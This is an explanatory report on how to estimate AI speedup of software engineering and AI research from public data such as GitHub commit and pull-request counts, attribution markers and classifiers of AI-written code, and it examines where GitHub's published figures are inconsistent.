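# Detecting AI speedup of research and engineering from public software data

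## What software traces are and what they are asked to show

Programmers keep much of their work on public platforms. Software traces are the public records this work leaves. GitHub, the largest platform, stores the code of open-source projects with a dated history of who changed what. Other services store finished packages, count downloads and collect bug reports. Because traces are dated and usually include the author's account name, researchers can count them over time and try to infer whether AI makes software engineers faster, including those who build AI.

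GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced new highs for the year. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub logged 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of changes) and 1.3 billion merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change a project) in the twelve months to September 30, 2026. AI systems wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. These figures show that developers use AI heavily, but they don't measure how much more developers get done, which is harder to determine from public data.

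### From an edited line to a user's download

Suppose a programmer maintains a small Python library that reads dates out of text, and a user notices that it rejects 29 February. The user leaves the first trace by opening an issue, a numbered and dated entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. The programmer then changes four lines of code on her laptop, where outsiders cannot see her work. She may rewrite the lines ten times, or have an AI system rewrite them, and the discarded attempts leave no record.

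Next she saves the work as a commit, a described set of changes to the code base. The commit records her name, the time and the exact lines she added and removed. It stays on her machine until she pushes it to the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history. Usually she pushes to a branch, a parallel version of the code where she can work without disturbing anyone else. Anyone can now read the commit if the repository is public, but outsiders can't see this step or most later ones if it is private.

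She then opens a pull request, which proposes to merge her branch into the main code. GitHub gives the request a number and stores its title, description, author and opening time. Other developers review it by commenting, asking for changes or approving it. GitHub records the time of each comment, so an outsider can work out how long the fix waited for review. Finally, a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges the request or closes it unmerged, and GitHub stores that time too.

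Merging can also destroy detail. Many projects "squash" a pull request on merging, which folds all its commits into one. The research organisation Epoch AI studied one such project, the public repository of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Each of the 7,524 pull requests merged there from April 2025 to June 2026 appears as a single commit on the main branch, however many commits its author made. Its commit counts are therefore not comparable with those of a project that does not squash. A smaller problem is that GitHub's interface lists at most 300 changed files per pull request, as *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) notes in a study of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on local machines. Data on the largest rewrites may therefore be incomplete.

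The date library's users don't get the fix until the maintainer publishes a release, which is a numbered version with a list of changes, and uploads it to a package registry. A registry is a public store of reusable code, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and it records each release's version number and upload time. Users' machines then download the new version and download counts rise, though automated systems account for some of those downloads. If the fix has broken something else, someone opens a new issue and the process repeats.

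Many lines of code make one commit, and dozens of pull requests may go into one release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a production hierarchy that runs from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each level uses the output of the level below and requires further effort for review, coordination and design. A tool that produces lines ten times faster therefore does not produce releases ten times faster if people still have to read, test and approve the code.

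### Three generations of coding tools

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely adopted AI coding assistant built on a language model. It worked as autocomplete. Programmers typed some code, or a comment in plain English, and Copilot proposed a continuation that they could accept or ignore. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers soon used it to explain errors and write snippets. Demirer and colleagues do not count chatbots as a separate generation, because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides coding.

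Coding agents arrived in early 2025. These AI systems edit files, run code and submit changes with limited human direction. In the early form, the developer describes a task and supervises in real time while the agent searches the code base, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer approves the result and remains responsible for adding it to the project. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all work this way.

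Agents that work alone came soon after. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one to which a developer can assign an issue, as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request, then notifies the developer. The maintainer of the date library could assign it the leap-day bug and review the finished proposal later. Codex and Claude Code can work alone or under supervision, so in practice the boundary between the two depends on the size of the task and how closely anyone watches.

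These differences affect how visible AI use is in software traces. Autocomplete speeds up only the typing of lines, and the resulting commit looks like any other by the same person. A supervised agent writes whole files, and some agents add an attribution marker, an explicit sign of AI use, in the form of a line in the commit that names the AI as co-author. An agent working alone produces the commits and the pull request itself, often under an account or branch name that identifies it. AI's share of the work has therefore become easier to see as the tools have grown more independent, which explains some of the apparent growth in AI use.

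The scheme of Demirer and colleagues (May 2026) gave AI no part in the last two levels, projects and releases, and assumed that people review what agents produce. Some projects have since given agents much of the review as well. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes "software factories", teams of agents that sort incoming pull requests, reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it before a human merges it. Vercel built one for its AI SDK, a package with more than 20 million npm downloads a week, after the backlog passed 1,000 open issues and neared 800 pull requests. Other projects, including Flue and tldraw, now refuse all pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI has usually written them, and have their own agents do the work. Such a policy removes outsiders' pull requests from the public traces, even though the amount of software work may well be increasing.

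### Activity, shipped output, uplift and research speedup

Discussions of AI and programming run together four quantities that can move very differently.

Activity is the volume of recorded work, such as lines, commits and pull requests, whatever its value. It is the easiest thing to count and to inflate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that committed in mid-2025 to doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Engineers can meet a target like that by building twice as much or by splitting the same work into pull requests half the size. Even without a target, activity is weak evidence of value. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* treats merged pull requests as evidence of engineering work but not as a direct measure of user adoption, revenue or strategic importance.

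Shipped output is the releases, packages and apps that developers publish for others to use. It is closer to what people care about, but it includes releases that nobody downloads.

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises what the same people achieve in the same time, other things equal. An uplift of 1.5 means they achieve 50% more. Nobody can observe the same team in the same month both with and without AI, so experimenters assign the tool at random and compare the groups. Demirer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which autocomplete raised developers' productivity by roughly 26%, while agents from early 2025 reduced that of experienced developers by 19%. Both results concern tools that are now well out of date. Public traces are more current and cover far more people, but they come from developers who chose when to start using AI and may have started in a busy month.

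Research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress in AI research. Coding is only part of that research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Experiments need chips, and writing code faster does not provide more of them, so a large uplift in coding could yield a small research speedup. The reverse is also possible, since an AI system might contribute an important idea that takes ten lines of code to implement.

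Activity, shipped output, uplift and research speedup can differ widely, as in this invented example. Five engineers at an AI company maintain a tool that its researchers use to train models. In the year before they adopt coding agents, they merge 400 pull requests and publish 10 releases. In the year after, they merge 1,200 and publish 12. Activity has tripled, and shipped output has risen by a fifth. But the team also worked longer hours in the second year for a product launch. Suppose those hours alone would have raised the count to 11 releases. The uplift from the agents is then 12/11, or about 1.09, though this figure is too low if the second year's releases were larger. The research speedup can't be calculated from these numbers. If the researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power, a better training tool hardly changes their pace, and the research speedup stays close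 to 1.

The gap between activity and output also appears among real developers. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that commits rose several times more than releases after developers adopted AI tools.

### Why outsiders want this evidence

Whether AI makes programmers more productive matters to employers and economists. It also matters for AI governance, because AI systems could come to do most of the work of developing new AI systems, which is called automated AI research. Better systems could then build still better ones, and progress could speed up before the public knew.

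The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on this possibility in July 2025 with participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. According to the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now. The report calls it a potential source of "major strategic surprise" because research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. Humans would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to its results.

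Companies use new models internally before they release them, and outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose. Toner and colleagues call these disclosures patchy and give several reasons. Companies have little incentive to put effort into gathering the data. How a company uses its own models may be part of its competitive advantage. A company seeking investment also has a motive to publish favorable numbers.

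Even an invited inspector can pass on only part of what it sees. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to non-public data. METR's main finding, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a change in total pace, which extra staff and chips can also raise, whereas the research speedup is only the part that AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore cannot assess most of the support for METR's conclusion. An inspector's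 findings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the company's models of July 15, almost four months earlier. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Most proposals for closing the gap rely on the companies to provide more information. The think tank IFP recommends that they publish information on trends in automation and that Congress legislate for transparency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tracking the share of commits that AI agents write, a measure similar to a software trace, but considers the leading laboratories best placed to collect it. Chan and colleagues advise third parties to make estimates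 from public sources, but their suggested starting points are how companies distribute their computing power and how many researchers they employ, not code repositories. The case for software traces is mainly that they are practical to use, because they are already public and dated, and outsiders can collect them without a company's permission.

Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the dispute between people who expect rapid acceleration and people who expect a plateau, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. One observer might see a rising share of AI-written commits as the start of a feedback loop, while another might compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

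Whether software traces can reveal real uplift is a separate question from whether they could give early warning that AI development itself is being automated. To detect uplift, an analyst must isolate the part of a rise in recorded activity that reflects people achieving more because of AI. Researchers can test whether this is possible now, using data on developers who did and did not adopt AI tools. Early warning faces different obstacles, because the leading companies keep the code that trains their best models in private repositories, and because a commit records work that a person or agent has already done. Analysts might therefore use traces to measure uplift among open-source developers quite accurately and still miss a sharp acceleration inside a single company.

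## Counting commits and pull requests, and checking the counts

To infer AI speedup from public software data, an analyst first has to count commits and pull requests. They can download GH Archive (a free public log of GitHub activity), query GitHub's APIs, or use the totals GitHub publishes. These sources give different counts because each leaves out different work.

### Where the counts come from

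GH Archive stores events from public repositories, such as pushes and newly opened pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found missing dates and incomplete commit records in it, especially after mid-2024. They concluded that the archive is useful for finding active developers but not for measuring how much they do. The gaps overlap with the arrival of coding agents in early 2025. An analyst who compared commits in 2023 and 2025 would miss a larger share of the 2025 commits and so understate the growth.

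Demirer and colleagues instead used GitHub's REST API, which lets a program request a particular developer's records. They listed developers and downloaded each one's commits and pull requests up to March 2026. They kept the author, time and message of every commit, and the creator, date, requested reviewers and branch name of every pull request. They then totaled each developer's commits and pull requests by week.

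This method has gaps too. It misses all work in private repositories. The researchers also collected only the main branch of each repository, so experiments abandoned on side branches do not count. The interface returns only what still exists on the day of the query, so it omits anything users have deleted. Deletion can distort the trend as well as the total, because developers have had years to delete their work from 2020 and only weeks to delete last month's. A download made today therefore makes recent months look busier by comparison. An analyst can check for this by saving a copy at regular intervals and seeing whether the count for a given month shrinks from one copy to the next.

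Only GitHub can count the work done in private repositories. In the year to August 2025, they accounted for 81.5% of contributions (pushes, new issues and pull requests, comments and reviews), according to GitHub's 2025 report. But GitHub's annual reports differ in what they count. The 2025 report covered public activity unless it stated otherwise, and GitHub removed bots where it could identify them. The totals in the 2026 report generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes. The treatment of bots matters more than it used to because some coding agents work from bot accounts, and a filter designed to remove routine automation could remove their work as well.

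GitHub also publishes the Innovation Graph, a free quarterly dataset that starts in 2020 and covers pushes, repositories and developers by country or region. In its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, GitHub invites outsiders to analyse the files, which makes this the easiest official series to check.

### What GitHub has reported

GitHub's 2025 report gives the earlier totals in the table below. For 2026, EconoTimes gives the annual figures and the most exact count for September. The monthly counts for April and August come from *Hatalmasat nőtt a GitHub az AI-forradalom miatt* (2026), on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu.

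| Period | Total, in GitHub's own terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 986 million commits, nearly 100 million of them in August | GitHub |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 43.2 million merged pull requests a month | GitHub |
| April 2026 | 1.4 billion commits | HardverFokusz.hu |
| August 2026 | 2.9 billion commits | HardverFokusz.hu |
| September 2026 | 7.38 billion commits | EconoTimes |
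| October 2025 to September 2026 | 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes, 1.3 billion merged pull requests | EconoTimes |

EconoTimes also reports that agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March, which implies about 18 million in March. Agents' share that month was 17%, so developers and agents together opened about 108 million. In September the agents' share was more than 40%, so the total was fewer than 275 million.

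Subtracting the agents' share leaves about 90 million other pull requests in March and up to 165 million in September. So even pull requests that GitHub did not attribute to agents may have grown by up to about 80% in six months. More people may have joined, the same people may have worked faster with AI, or agents may have started some of these requests without leaving a recognisable sign.

### Checking whether the commit counts agree

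Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports that monthly commits grew sixfold in a year. EconoTimes puts the rise at more than fivefold. Dividing 7.38 billion commits by six and by five gives 1.2 to 1.5 billion for September 2025, but GitHub's 2025 report gave nearly 100 million for August 2025. Commits did not multiply by twelve or more in a month, so the two figures must be counts of different things.

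A table in the 2025 report explains part of the gap. It lists a monthly average of 82.19 million "code pushes", or 986 million a year, which is the number GitHub elsewhere calls commits. GitHub's later post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, uses both words for the same figure. The 2025 series therefore counts pushes, and a single push can upload several commits.

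The number of commits per push varies. The totals for the year to September 2026 give an average of 1.9. GitHub's *Still Committing Like Crazy*, a post from the platform's early years, lists daily counts for one week that average 3.5 commits per push, with a low of 2.5 on Sunday and a high of 5.5 on Monday. The August and September figures differ by a factor of 12 to 15, and converting pushes to commits accounts for a factor of only about 2 to 3.5.

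Private repositories could account for the rest of the gap. GitHub's general rule implies that the 2025 push count covers only public activity, which makes up 18.5% of contributions. If so, and if pushes split between public and private in the same proportion, including private pushes would multiply the count by 5.4. The two corrections together give a factor between about 10 and 19, which is enough to include the gap.

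This reconstruction is plausible but not certain, because the 2025 report is inconsistent about which repositories its figures cover. Its pushes and newly opened pull requests add up to about 1.56 billion for the year, but it lists only 1.12 billion contributions of all kinds in public repositories. The push count, the pull request count or both must therefore include private work, and GitHub does not say which.

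Mixing up pushes and commits has produced a misleading growth rate. In April 2026 Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in the year. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) took its headline from this comparison. But the 1 billion figure counts pushes, and 275 million commits a week is about 1.2 billion a month, no more than the number implied for September 2025. If the September and April counts use the same definition, commits hardly grew between those months.

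The 2026 figures don't quite fit together either. Subtracting September's 7.4 billion commits from the annual total of 34.3 billion leaves 26.9 billion for the other eleven months. If commits never fell from one month to the next, the seven months from October to April had at most 1.4 billion each, and the four from May to August had at most 2.9 billion each. That adds up to at most 21.4 billion, which is 5.5 billion too few. The April and August counts most likely use a narrower definition than the September and annual ones, perhaps because they leave out some repositories or branches.

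A change of definition would also help to explain why the published count rose 2.5-fold from August to September 2026. The count had taken the previous four months to double, according to *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026). September had 22 working days and August 21, so the calendar explains very little. If the August figure comes from the announcement reported in Campbell's August 20 article, it cannot cover the whole month, but six more weeks of growth at the earlier pace would have added only about 30%.

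If GitHub undercounted every month from October to August by the same proportion, a rough correction for the missing 5.5 billion commits would raise August's count to at least 3.6 billion. September's count would then be at most double August's. That is still very fast growth, and some of it may come from tools that save automatic checkpoints as commits. The press accounts don't define either monthly count, so the jump is poor evidence that software work more than doubled in a month.

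The figures for merged pull requests are more reliable. The 1.3 billion merged in the year to September 2026 average 108 million a month, 2.5 times the 2025 average. Tom's Hardware reports a fourfold rise over the year, which would put September 2026 at about 175 million. That is compatible with the ceiling of 275 million opened that month. It also fits an average of 108 million if most of the growth came late, and GitHub did see activity pick up around June. Merged pull requests are the best choice for an analyst who can follow only one of GitHub's totals, because a person or, increasingly, an agent has to accept each change, so a tool that merely saves its work more often does not inflate the count.

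### Testing for a break from trend

GitHub was growing long before anyone used AI to write code, so an analyst has to compare recent growth with a projection of the earlier trend to find out whether something changed.

She can do this with two monthly series that run from January 2019 to March 2026, the number of pull requests merged and the number of repositories created. GitHub's search function can count both for public repositories. For each series she fits the following equation to the six years from 2019 to 2024, before coding agents spread:

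log(yₜ) = a + b·t + sₘ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the count in month t, a sets the starting level and b is the constant monthly growth rate. The term sₘ adjusts for the calendar month, so that a quiet December does not look like a decline, and eₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. She uses logarithms because constant percentage growth then appears as a straight line. She extends the line through the fifteen months from January 2025 and divides each actual count by the predicted one. A ratio of 1.3 means 30% more activity than the earlier trend predicted.

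Whether 1.3 is remarkable depends on how accurate the method's forecasts usually are. She can test this by fitting the equation to 2019–2022 and predicting 2023, when there were no coding agents. If that forecast is also off by 30%, the later ratio is not evidence of a break. This test is safer than relying on the default margins of error in statistical software, which assume that each month's forecast error is independent of the last, because in practice one busy month tends to follow another. She should also choose January 2025 as the break date before looking at the data. If she tries every month and reports the most striking result, she will probably find a "break" even in a series that has none.

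Running the test on both new repositories and merged pull requests helps to interpret the result. A surge in only new repositories would suggest that people are starting projects rather than completing more work on existing ones. Demirer and colleagues report that new repositories and pull requests have both increased substantially since early 2025.

The published totals allow a crude version of the same test. Merged pull requests averaged 35 million a month in GitHub's 2024 reporting year and 43.2 million in its 2025 one, a rise of 23%. At that rate they would have averaged about 54 million a month in the year to September 2026. The actual average was 108 million, twice as many. But two points are a weak basis for a trend, and coverage may again differ. In the 2025 report, GitHub attributes the merged pull requests to public repositories, whereas its 2026 totals generally include private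 ones. The fourfold annual rise is better evidence of a real break, if GitHub used the same definition for both figures.

Even a clear break does not identify its cause. The Innovation Graph tracks cross-border collaboration, meaning the pushes and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. This collaboration grew by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, the second-fastest rate since 2020. The fastest was 21%, in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, and the third-fastest was 9%, in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. A test that ignored the pandemic would flag 2020 as a larger break than anything AI has caused in this series. The pandemic also bends the trend line that the analyst extends into 2025, so she should rerun the test without the 2020 data to see whether the result holds.

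The baseline, the 2019–2024 trend, already includes any speedup from autocomplete. The ratio therefore measures only the acceleration since the start of 2025 and may understate AI's total effect on activity.

### What else moves the totals

*Commit size.* A developer who used to save a day's work as one commit and now saves it as five makes five times as many commits without doing more work. GitHub's post on the 986 million pushes describes smaller, more frequent commits as increasingly normal, and recommends them because small changes are easier to debug and undo. An analyst can check for this by measuring the lines and files changed per commit. If the number of commits doubles while their average size halves, the total volume of changed code stays the same. Pull requests can shrink too, and the post reports more short, single-purpose ones.

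The 2025 data on discussion fit this pattern. Developers opened 20% more pull requests and 11% more issues than the year before, but the number of comments on them barely changed, so each received less discussion on average. Smaller changes may need less discussion, or reviewers may have failed to keep up, but the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

Activity counts vary with the calendar. In an early week for which GitHub published daily counts, developers made 83,922 pushes on Tuesday and 35,405 on Saturday. A month with five weekends therefore has less activity than one with four, and holidays have a similar effect. For this reason, GitHub's 2025 report compares August with the previous August rather than with July. Year-on-year comparisons remove the calendar effect but are slow to show a change, since a surge that began last month raises only one of the past year's twelve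 monthly comparisons.

*New accounts.* More than 36 million developers joined GitHub in the year to August 2025, bringing the total above 180 million. Accounts and pushes both grew by about a quarter, so pushes per account hardly changed. The 25% rise in pushes alone is therefore not evidence of uplift. Individuals may still have become faster, since newcomers probably push less than established users and may have lowered the average.

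Some new accounts and repositories involve hardly any software development. Demirer and colleagues suspect that users created many of them only to try out coding tools, so they kept only people who had made commits at least eleven weeks before adopting a tool. Analysts of platform totals can similarly follow a fixed group of accounts, such as those already active in 2022. Such a group loses members over time as people change jobs or lose interest, so its total tends to fall even if those who remain work faster.

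In December 2024 GitHub launched Copilot Free, a free version of its AI assistant, and sign-ups then rose well above the company's projections. This complicates the break test because the launch came within weeks of the first coding agents. A jump in early 2025 could reflect more capable agents, new users drawn in by the lower price, or both. The lower price is also an AI effect, but it works by adding users and doesn't necessarily make existing users more productive.

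Changes in access rules can also raise the counts with no AI involved. GitHub's activity data for Syria rose sharply from the end of 2025, after the relaxation of sanctions allowed GitHub to offer more of its services there. Syria is too small to affect the world total much, but it shows that a difference between countries may have a legal cause. The Innovation Graph's breakdown by economy makes such cases fairly easy to spot.

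### Outages and servers as an outside check

GitHub's hardware provides evidence that does not depend on how the company defines a commit. Tom's Hardware reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores, 160 petabytes of storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity during 2026 to keep up with AI-generated code. Campbell reports that a new traffic peak still led to "capacity failures" and an outage in August. At its conference in October, GitHub acknowledged that growth had repeatedly affected the service during the year, according to Hüber's *GitHub* (2026). Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026) recorded eight incidents of degraded performance that month.

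GitHub's purchases of millions of processor cores and new storage are strong evidence that its load rose, and that the growth in its totals is more than a change in how it counts, because hardware costs money and changing a definition doesn't. The purchases are much weaker evidence of how many commits there were. The new storage comes to almost 5 megabytes for each of the year's 34.3 billion commits, far more than an ordinary code change needs, so GitHub must have bought most of it for other data, backup copies or future growth.

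Load can also grow faster than the work behind it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes GitHub's Vlad Fedorov as saying that one pull request can involve storage, automated tests, search, notifications, permission checks and several databases. When one of these slows down, other programs retry their requests, which adds more traffic. An agent that fails the tests and tries again ten times can therefore burden the servers far more than a person who gets the change right the first time, even though each produces one merged pull request. Outages are weaker evidence than purchases, because a faulty update can take down a site with plenty of spare capacity.

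## Identifying which work AI did

GitHub's totals include work by both people and AI systems. To separate the two, analysts can search for attribution markers, the explicit signs that many AI tools leave in a project. They can also train a classifier, a program that estimates from the code itself whether AI wrote it. Markers are good evidence where they appear, but a lot of AI-written code has none. A classifier can detect some of this unmarked code, though it makes more mistakes.

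### Attribution markers

Markers differ from tool to tool. By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line to the commit message, GitHub's own agent works from a bot account, and Codex opens pull requests from branches whose names begin with codex/. A project may also contain a file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions for agents on how to build and test the code. This file shows that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote. AGENTS.md doesn't identify the agent, because Codex, Cursor, Copilot and several others read it.

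*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for markers of more than 50 agents. On February 21, 2026, markers in files alone revealed agent use in 12.08% of the projects. Adding markers in commits raised the estimate to 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%.

Analysts who search for only one kind of marker can miss nearly all of an AI tool's commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined searches for four kinds: bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tool names added to authors' names, and configuration files. They searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories from GitHub and other platforms, and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in its October 2025 snapshot. The bot-account search, which they say most adoption studies rely on, found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. Nearly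 all the others had only a signature in the commit message.

Commits and pull requests also reveal different agents. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit data with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but they found only 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, the figures were 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They explain that Codex works in the cloud and submits pull requests, and that squashing these often removes the agent's name from the commit record. Over the same months, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories with Claude Code commits.

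The choice between commits and pull requests also changes what AI appears to be used for. Devin, an agent made by Cognition, leaves markers in both. Among those whose titles or messages stated a type, new features made up 45% of pull requests and 21% of commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits. The two samples come from different sets of projects, which may explain part of the difference.

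Markers produce false matches too. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 matches by hand. Every bot-account match was correct, as were 92% of the configuration-file matches. Of the matches on signatures in commit messages, 75% were correct in the October 2025 snapshot and about 91% in the April 2026 one. Searches of author names can also pick up people called Claude. A badly written search can also miss real matches. Khosravani and Mockus's first pattern for Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from users' descriptions, matched four commits in the October snapshot, and the corrected pattern matched 312,705.

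Some researchers also use markers to date adoption. Demirer and colleagues treat the day of a developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file as the day she adopted Claude Code. Data from heavily used packages suggest that such dates are right on average but often wrong in individual cases. Of 228 repositories with both an instruction file and marked commits, 94 added the file first, 98 had a marked commit first, and 36 had both on the same day.

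### Classifying the code itself

Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as checking whether a year is a leap year.

The classifier needed examples of both human and AI code. The researchers took human-written functions from GitHub that dated from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. Because programming styles change, they added human-written functions from later sets of test problems. To make an AI counterpart for each function, they had one language model describe in English what the function did and a second write new code from that description alone. Both functions in a pair therefore did the same job, which pushed the classifier to learn differences in style rather than in subject. An earlier version of *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025)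 reports 4,000 human examples and names GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini as the models that wrote the AI versions.

On examples held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96. This means that if someone picks one AI function and one human function at random, the classifier gives the AI function the higher score 96% of the time. It still flags some human code and misses some AI code, so the raw share of flagged functions is a biased estimate of AI use. The 2025 version corrects for this. Let y be the true share of AI-written functions, t the share of AI functions that the classifier flags, and f the share of human functions that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is then

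d = t·y + f·(1 − y), which gives y = (d − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions (t = 0.9) and 10% of human-written ones (f = 0.1). If it flags 34% of all functions, the estimated share written by AI is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%.

The correction works only if t and f are the same in real projects as in the test examples. Suppose AI still writes 30% of functions, but newer models write in a style that the classifier catches only 70% of the time. The classifier then flags 28% of all functions, and the formula gives 22.5%. An error in f matters most when AI use is low. If programmers' style has drifted so that the classifier wrongly flags 15% of human functions, the formula gives about 6% AI use where there is none.

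Daniotti et al. examined the first problem by testing the classifier on code from newer models. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the archive of the study's data, lists these as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The classifier still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on newer models' code improved its accuracy. All four models are now old, so anyone who applies the method to 2026 code should retrain the classifier. Programmers also often edit what an AI has written, which makes real code messier than the examples, and deliberately rewriting AI code in a human style defeats most detectors.

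The researchers applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 31 million commits between 2019 and 2024. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by US developers at the end of 2024. The share was 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The 2025 version put Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%, although many Chinese programmers use another platform, Gitee. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced developers used it for 27%.

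The timing supports these estimates. The US share jumped after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas a drift in human style would more likely have produced a gradual rise. But the 2025 version kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so it excluded small AI edits to existing code. A classifier of this kind also can't identify which tool wrote the code.

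### Why adoption estimates differ

Published estimates of the share of work done by AI range from below 1% to above 30%. The table shows how much the unit being counted varies between them. Its second, third and fourth rows come from the GitHub repositories behind the most used packages in sixteen registries; 3,533 of these repositories had commits in the year to July 2026. The pull request figure comes from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which reports a running count called the Coding Agents Index.

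| Where | When | Unit | Share with a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects (Robbes and colleagues) | February 2026; end of May 2026 | projects | 22.20% to 28.66%; 31.63% to 38.23% |
| Heavily used packages | year to July 2026 | repositories with commits | 19.4% |
| Heavily used packages | August 2025 | commits | 0.48% |
| Heavily used packages | July 2026 | commits | 5.32% |
| 315,426 projects with at least one marked commit (Khosravani and Mockus) | March 2026 | commits, excluding bots | 6.7% |
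| 600 recent public pull requests (Amplifying) | June 2026 | pull requests | 21% |
| US developers on GitHub (Daniotti et al.) | end of 2024 | Python functions, by classifier | 29% |

The largest difference is between counting projects and counting commits. A project counts as an adopter if it contains even one marked commit. In the heavily used packages, 19.4% of active repositories had at least one marked commit during the year, but only 2.93% of all commits were marked. Ten repositories supplied 41% of the marked commits. The share of projects that count as adopters also depends on the length of the period, because a project has more chances to qualify in a year than in a month. In July 2026 alone, 15.4% of the repositories with commits had a marked one.

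The choice of projects changes the result as well. Robbes and colleagues found more adoption among young projects, though large, mature projects adopted agents about as often as small, immature ones. In fifteen projects chosen for their many contributors, 0.54% of commits in the first half of 2026 named an AI as author or co-author. This sample was biased towards the programming language C. The same search found 3.57% in the heavily used packages. Adding two more kinds of marker to the search raised these figures to 1.05% and 4.13%, so the choice of projects mattered more here than the choice of markers.

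A single company can account for most of the marked commits in a category. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had markers on 6.84% of their commits, the highest rate of any large registry. Microsoft's own repositories supplied 96% of those marked commits, and without them the rate was 0.88%.

Finally, markers miss undisclosed AI use, which a classifier can find. Autocomplete and code pasted from a chatbot, the main ways to use AI for programming in 2024, leave no marker. This helps explain how AI could write 29% of US developers' new Python functions at the end of 2024 while only 0.48% of commits in heavily used packages had a marker eight months later. The two figures also differ in unit and population, which accounts for some of the gap. But 0.48% is probably far too low as an estimate of the share of work involving AI.

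### What one unit of AI work represents

By late August 2026, the Coding Agents Index had attributed 136.1 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub to 22 agents. Claude Code accounted for 77% of that total. Amplifying warns against reading this as a ranking because the units differ. It counts most other agents by commits, but counts Codex by pull requests because Codex doesn't sign commits.

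Agents also save their work at different rates. Replit's agent makes a checkpoint commit, an automatic save, after every prompt, so three requests to change the color of a button produce three commits. The index contains 8.8 million of these checkpoints, but the agent never opens a pull request, so Replit is missing from any ranking by pull requests. Amplifying divides each agent's commits by the pull requests it opened and gets 25 for Claude Code, 17 for Cursor, 2 for Copilot and 1 for Google's Jules.

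Claude Code's share falls from 77% to about a third if we count only pull requests. Of the roughly 13 million pull requests from the six agents that Amplifying compares, Codex had opened 5.1 million and Claude Code 4.2 million. Claude Code's count is uncertain because Amplifying finds its pull requests by matching text in their descriptions. Pull requests are still the better unit for comparing agents that open them, since one usually corresponds to one task.

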